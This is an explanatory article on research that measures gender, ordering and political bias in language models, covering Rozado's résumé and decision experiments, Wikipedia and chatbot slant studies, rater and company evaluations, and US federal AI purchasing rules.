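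Rozado got similar results with other templates and with lists of 26 to 820 adjectives, so the gaps do not depend on one set of insults. His tests did not identify the cause. OpenAI's raters may have treated groups differently, or the training examples may have contained more abuse of women than of men. A higher score does not always benefit the group, because a filter that is quick to flag sentences about a group may also block harmless writing by its members. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) examines the risk that filters will remove stories about people's identities and experiences.

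### Choosing between two résumés

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (May 2025), Rozado applied the same idea to hiring. He gave 22 models a job description and two résumés for the same profession, one with a male name and one with a female name, and asked which candidate was more qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. A model that judged only the content would choose the same résumé both times, and so pick the man once and the woman once. A model that always chose the first résumé would also pick each once, so order effects don't distort the gender comparison.

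With 70 professions and ten job descriptions for each, the models made 30,690 valid choices and picked the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 models favoured women overall, as did the combined results for each of the 70 professions, although the gap for carpenters was not statistically significant. If *f* is the share of pairs in which the woman won both before and after the swap, and *m* the share in which the man did, women's share of all choices is (1 + *f* − *m*)/2. A share of 56.9% therefore means that *f* exceeded *m* by about 14 percentage points.

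Rozado's statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it compares the women's share with the men's as if they came from two separate samples, although one is 100% minus the other. This raises the test statistic from about 24 to the 34 he reported. The overall finding holds at either value, but the significance of small gaps for individual models is less certain. The figures in his 2026 Manhattan Institute report do not have this problem.

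The result also depended on asking the models to choose between candidates. When they scored each résumé alone from 1 to 10, women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61, a negligible difference. *FAIRE* (2025), which also covers résumés scored singly, reports mixed results. For example, GPT-4o raised its scores for male names in IT, while Claude 3.5 Haiku slightly favoured women. Rozado argues that side-by-side comparison reveals a bias that separate scoring hides. Another possible explanation is that the name decides the choice only when two candidates are nearly tied, as his were by design.

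In the version of the study published in *PeerJ Computer Science*, Rozado (2026) added that models favoured women more strongly in professions that employ more women in the United States (*r* = 0.48). This suggests that ordinary job stereotypes operate alongside a general preference for women. Other research has found stereotypes that work against women. According to the review in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), Sivakaminathan and Musi found that job advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and that ChatGPT carried this framing into its assessments of candidates.

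The order of the résumés had the largest effect. Models chose the first résumé 63.5% of the time, and only one of the 22 models preferred the second. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) also reports that order effects are mostly larger than gender effects, but it adds that their direction depends on candidate quality. Models favoured the first of two strong candidates and the later of two weak ones. Rozado used polished résumés written by leading models, so his figure may not apply to weak applicants.

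A City Journal article on the résumé study called the problem "systemic" because larger models and those that reason at length did no better. Rozado was more cautious in the journal version, where he described most of the effects as very small to moderate. He wrote that they had limited impact on any single decision but could add up over many applicants.

### The 2026 report on fairness

For the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado extended the test to 20 models and 24 kinds of decision. Twelve were favourable to the person chosen, such as a promotion, a mortgage or asylum, and 12 were unfavourable, such as a layoff, an eviction or deportation. Ten leading models wrote the op-eds, medical reports and other documents used to make the choices. The table compares his main results with those for résumés. Its effect size is Cohen's *h*, which for two proportions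 *p*₁ and *p*₂ is 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Experiment | Choice measured | Share | Effect size (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, names only | Woman | 56.9% | 0.28 |
| Résumés, names and gender field | Woman | 58.9% | 0.36 |
| Favourable decisions, names only | Woman | 54.1% | 0.16 |
| Favourable decisions, names and gender field | Woman | 56.4% | 0.26 |
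| Unfavourable decisions, names and gender field | Woman | 48.7% | −0.05 |
| Résumés | First-listed candidate | 63.5% | 0.55 |
| Favourable decisions | First-listed candidate | 57.2% | 0.29 |

The preference for women was not significant in the two medical decisions, over emergency treatment and an organ transplant. Models also chose men and women about equally often for unfavourable outcomes such as layoffs and evictions, whereas a general preference for women would have led them to choose men more often. The only significant gap among the unfavourable decisions was in relationship disputes, where models blamed men more often. The order effect was also weaker or absent in unfavourable decisions.

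Ethnicity made little difference. Across all models, white candidates did worse in favourable decisions when the document stated ethnicity, but the effect was extremely small (Cramér's *V* = 0.035, on a scale from 0 to 1). It disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field and left only the names. He found no significant ethnic differences in unfavourable decisions.

Rozado presents the experiments as a way to explore which idea of fairness prevails in current AI systems. Individual fairness means treating similar people alike, whatever their group, while group fairness may require treating similar people differently so that outcomes become more equal. The experiments cannot distinguish between these ideas because the swap gives both groups identical documents, so equal treatment and equal outcomes would both produce an even split. A preference for women is inconsistent with both, so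 it cannot show which principle a developer had in mind.

His main recommendation is to remove gender, ethnicity and, where possible, revealing names from what the model sees. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Deleting the gender field only reduced the gap from 12.8 to 8.2 percentage points. In the résumé study, the models chose men and women equally often when he replaced names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the man. But the models had no information about gender, so alternating the labels guaranteed a roughly even result. Rozado calls this a "sanity check" in the journal version. Real applications also contain other clues that artificial documents may lack, such as how people describe their experience.

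He therefore also advises organisations to keep auditing outcomes by group, disclose which kind of fairness they have chosen and give people a way to appeal. For the order effect, he recommends running each decision several times with the candidates in random order and averaging the results. His data support this remedy more directly, since putting each candidate first equally often cancels a fixed preference for the first place. He also notes that models were more even-handed when they assessed candidates one at a time, which would avoid the order effect.

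## Political bias measured in open-ended text

In 2024 Rozado began measuring political lean in ordinary prose instead of quiz answers, starting with Wikipedia, which is part of the text that chatbots learn from.

### Wikipedia as a possible source

In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) gathered 1,628 political terms, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists, news outlets and think tanks. He took nearly all of them from existing lists to avoid cherry-picking. He then found the paragraphs that mentioned them in an October 2022 copy of English Wikipedia. For each term, he used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to label the sentiment towards it in up to 200 paragraphs as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), a method called automated annotation.

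On average, right-leaning American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and news outlets appeared in more negative contexts than left-leaning ones. So did right-leaning prime ministers of Western countries. Rozado called the tendency mild to moderate. He found no difference for American think tanks and a negligible one for British MPs.

To see whether AI systems contain the same pattern, Rozado trained word embeddings on Wikipedia and measured how close each political term was to positive and negative words. The results correlated mildly to moderately with those from OpenAI's embeddings. He thought the most likely explanation was that Wikipedia had influenced the models, but he could not rule out an unknown factor that affected both. News coverage is an obvious candidate for that factor, since Wikipedia's editors cite it and developers probably train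 on it.

Tilman Bayer reviewed the work in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps* for The Signpost, a newspaper that covers Wikipedia for its editors. He praised the published data and the use of outside lists, but objected that Rozado had not compared the automated labels with human ratings. Rozado's main check used 24 terms with obvious connotations, such as "prosperity" and "Joseph Goebbels", which are much easier to label. Bayer reprinted a paragraph stating that a Connecticut union had often clashed with the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank. The model labelled the paragraph negative towards the institute, although the statement only describes a conflict.

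Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations were American, so Bayer also suspected that Rozado had judged an international encyclopedia by an American standard. Among Western leaders, Tony Abbott had the lowest score and Scott Morrison was close to the top. Both led Australia's main centre-right party, so a person's record can affect the score more than their political side does.

Bayer's most fundamental objection was that Rozado assumed a neutral encyclopedia would show equal sentiment towards left and right, whereas Wikipedia's policy tells editors to represent published sources in proportion. If those sources are harsher on one side, fairly or not, editors who follow the policy will reproduce that difference. Rozado's data support a difference in tone for American figures, but they cannot show that Wikipedia's editors caused it.

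In October 2024 he moved from training text to chatbots' own writing, asking them about Britain and the European Union. Rozado (2024), in *The Politics of AI*, a report for the Centre for Policy Studies, found that 23 of 24 models gave left-leaning answers in almost every category. The exception was a model designed to lean right. A GPT model again labelled the answers, according to Attenborough (2024), in *'Woke' chatbots discriminate against free speech, according to new study*. Silvera (2024), in *How does your AI assistant vote?*, noted that on housing the models stressed rent controls and rarely mentioned building more homes. An answer can therefore lean by what it leaves out, which a multiple-choice test would miss.

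### Counting partisan phrases

The Manhattan Institute report of January 2025 is Rozado's broadest attempt to measure political lean. He studied 20 conversational models, six base models, and LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, which he had trained on partisan text. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures, or 5,160 texts in all.

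His newest measure compares a model's vocabulary with that of the US Congress. It adapts a method that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used on American newspapers in 2010. Rozado took congressional remarks from 2010 to 2022 and scored every two-word phrase by how unevenly the parties used it:

χ² = (*r* · *d*′ − *d* · *r*′)² / [(*r* + *d*)(*r* + *r*′)(*d* + *d*′)(*r*′ + *d*′)]

Here *r* and *d* are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and *r*′ and *d*′ count their uses of all other two-word phrases. Suppose each party uses 1,000 phrases in total, and Democrats say "minimum wage" 30 times and Republicans 10 times. The score is then (10 × 970 − 30 × 990)² / (40 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,960), or about 0.005. If both parties used the phrase 20 times, it would score zero. The usual chi-squared formula also multiplies by the total number of phrases, but leaving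 this out does not change the ranking because the total is the same for every phrase.

Rozado dropped very common generic phrases and phrases that were rare in *The New York Times*, then kept the 1,000 most partisan phrases for each party. Democratic phrases included "gun violence" and "voting rights", and Republican ones included "tax increases" and "southern border".

He then compared how often each model and each party used these phrases, with a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For two sets of proportions *P* and *Q*, with *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2, the standard formula is:

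JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means the model's language is closer to the Democrats'.

In a simplified example with only two phrases, Democrats use "gun violence" 75% of the time and "tax increases" 25%, and Republicans do the reverse. A model uses "gun violence" 60% of the time and "tax increases" 40%. Its divergence is 0.019 from the Democrats and 0.093 from the Republicans, and subtracting the second from the first gives a score of −0.074.

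All 20 conversational models scored closer to the Democrats. The base models did too, but much less so. Rozado checked the method by applying it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and comparing the scores with AllSides' ratings of the outlets' bias. The two correlated strongly (*r* = 0.80), so the method can put texts in roughly the right order from left to right. But the correlation would be the same if every score shifted by a fixed amount, so this check cannot show that zero is the neutral point.

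A score of zero may not be politically neutral. RightWingGPT scored only slightly Republican, while LeftWingGPT scored strongly Democratic. Rozado suggested that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, though he called this speculative. If ordinary writers also used the two phrases in the example 60 to 40, a model that copied them would score −0.074 without favouring either party. "Voting rights" was also both a policy topic in the prompts and a Democratic phrase, so a model could gain Democratic points by repeating the question.

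### Letting another model judge

For two further measures, Rozado had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini label the same texts. It classified each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and each text about a public figure as negative, neutral or positive towards that person. All the conversational models gave mostly left-leaning recommendations, and they tended to write more positively about left-of-centre figures. Base models showed the same tendencies more weakly. The sentiment measure has the baseline problem that Bayer found in the Wikipedia study, because equally positive text about two groups of politicians is neutral only if their records merit equal treatment.

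The labelling model may itself be politically biased. If it treats progressive positions as centrist, it will miss some left-leaning text and understate the bias. It can also overstate the bias by labelling neutral text as left-leaning. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often classify neutral news articles this way. The models correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" articles and only 2.0% of "Far Right" ones. Rozado's labelling model recognised the intended slant of LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, which shows that it can tell strongly partisan texts apart. Distinguishing mild progressivism from centrism is harder, and he described no comparison with human readers for that task.

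For the last measure, Rozado repeated three political questionnaires, which again placed the conversational models left of centre. He thought the base models' mild lean in free text suggested that raw training text leans slightly left, but he acknowledged that their incoherent writing could have obscured the lean here too. If so, later training may not have increased the lean as much as the scores suggest. He also thought that Wikipedia, news and academic papers made up only a small part of the training text, and he did not settle on a cause. This makes Wikipedia less convincing as the main source of the lean than his 2024 report had suggested.

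### The combined ranking

To rank the models, Rozado converted each result *x* to a standard score, *z* = (*x* − μ)/σ, where μ is the average across models and σ their standard deviation. He then averaged each model's four standard scores. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased, followed by xAI's Grok Beta. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked as the most biased.

A standard score of zero means average for the group, which need not be politically neutral. If every model moved the same distance to the right, the group average (μ) would move with them and the ranking would not change. The evidence for a general left lean therefore has to come from the separate measures, each of which has its own doubtful zero point. The phrase counts and the automated labels also use the same texts, so agreement among the four measures is weaker confirmation than agreement among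 four independent studies would be.

Rozado warned that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking. Google's two Gemma models came 1st and 16th, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its score. Four of the five models ranked least biased were small, with about seven billion parameters or fewer. Weaker writing may have made them appear less biased, as Rozado suspected it had for base models.

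### Asking Americans to judge

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used people instead of a labelling model. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model had written them. Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw the same slant in the models of seven of them. That many Democrats agreed is good evidence that the lean is not just a product of Rozado's choice of labeller.

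The raters ordered the companies very differently from Rozado. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the second strongest in xAI's, while Google's average rating was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In a second round in late summer 2025, they rated Grok the most left-leaning model, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025). Newer versions could explain some of the change. But Rozado's questionnaires had placed Grok-3 comparatively near the centre in April 2025, weeks before the first ratings appeared, so the choice of method probably matters too.

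Human ratings measure perceived slant, and a true statement can seem slanted. Hall accepted this limit, and his team mostly chose questions about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. When models were told to be neutral, readers found their answers less slanted and rated them as better.

### Companies test their own models

OpenAI's own evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic covered in five ways, from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating personal opinions, covering one side more fully and refusing without good reason. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older models. Strongly worded liberal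 prompts caused more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. The score measures the amount of bias but not its direction, so it cannot confirm or refute a left lean. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed political bias, partly because slanted political questions are rare.

Anthropic followed in November with pairs of prompts that asked for the same task from opposite political sides. Its grader checked whether a model engaged equally well with both. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Axios reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as grader, and the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's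 *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite reply that did not do what the user had asked. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 later scored 95% and 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

Hall objected that companies should not grade themselves, and added that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The second point applies equally to Rozado's use of gpt-4o-mini. Grok's high score here is compatible with raters seeing it as left-leaning, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when a user asks an open question.

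### The Washington Post test

In June 2026, Schaul (2026) of the Washington Post put the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study to newer models for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Schaul limited each answer to 30 words and recorded by hand whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. Gab's Arya, which its makers advertise as conservative, did so half the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

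A 30-word answer has little room for a second side, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Schaul that the test did not reflect normal use. An independent rerun supports this objection. GPT-5.5's share of one-sided left answers fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. Some questions were also poor tests of balance, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, which many conservatives would oppose. When the rerun left out such questions and graded the full-length answers more strictly, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed some preference for the left, although AI models did that grading. The Post's figures therefore exaggerate how one-sided normal answers are, but the answers still lean left.

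The table shows the main comparisons. The models differ between columns, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

| Developer | Rozado, January 2025 (1 = least biased of 20) | American raters, May 2025 | Anthropic's even-handedness test, November 2025 | Washington Post, June 2026: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 19th | Least slanted | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7% |
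| xAI | Grok Beta, 2nd | Second most slanted | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 40% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6th | – | Two Claude models, 95% | Claude Opus 4.8, 43% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 17th | Most slanted | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 80% |
| DeepSeek | – | Close to neutral | – | V4 Pro, 70% |

OpenAI's models do comparatively badly in every column, while Google's are nearly last in Rozado's ranking but first in the other three. His ranking therefore doesn't show which current chatbot is most balanced.

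### From recommendations to federal purchasing rules

Rozado repeated his 2023 advice that AI systems should be accurate on facts and neutral on values. He also called for developers to publish measurements of their models' bias, for research into how models reach their answers, and for independent organisations to monitor the models. He added that governments could limit their purchases to systems that meet standards for transparency, interpretability and reducing bias. His combined ranking cannot provide the fixed threshold that such a standard needs, because it only compares models with one another.

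Six months later, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In a White House budget office memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told federal agencies how to apply the order. The memo names two principles for the language models that agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The overlap with Rozado's advice does not by itself show that he influenced the policy.

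The rules rely mostly on disclosure. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that they do not ban any particular model. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must ask vendors for model documentation, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to give feedback, and may ask about training and evaluations. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Crowell & Moring notes that an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own purchasing guidance on the two principles in May.

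Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. In his report, Rozado had likewise called it "suboptimal" to rely only on developers to make their models neutral and transparent.
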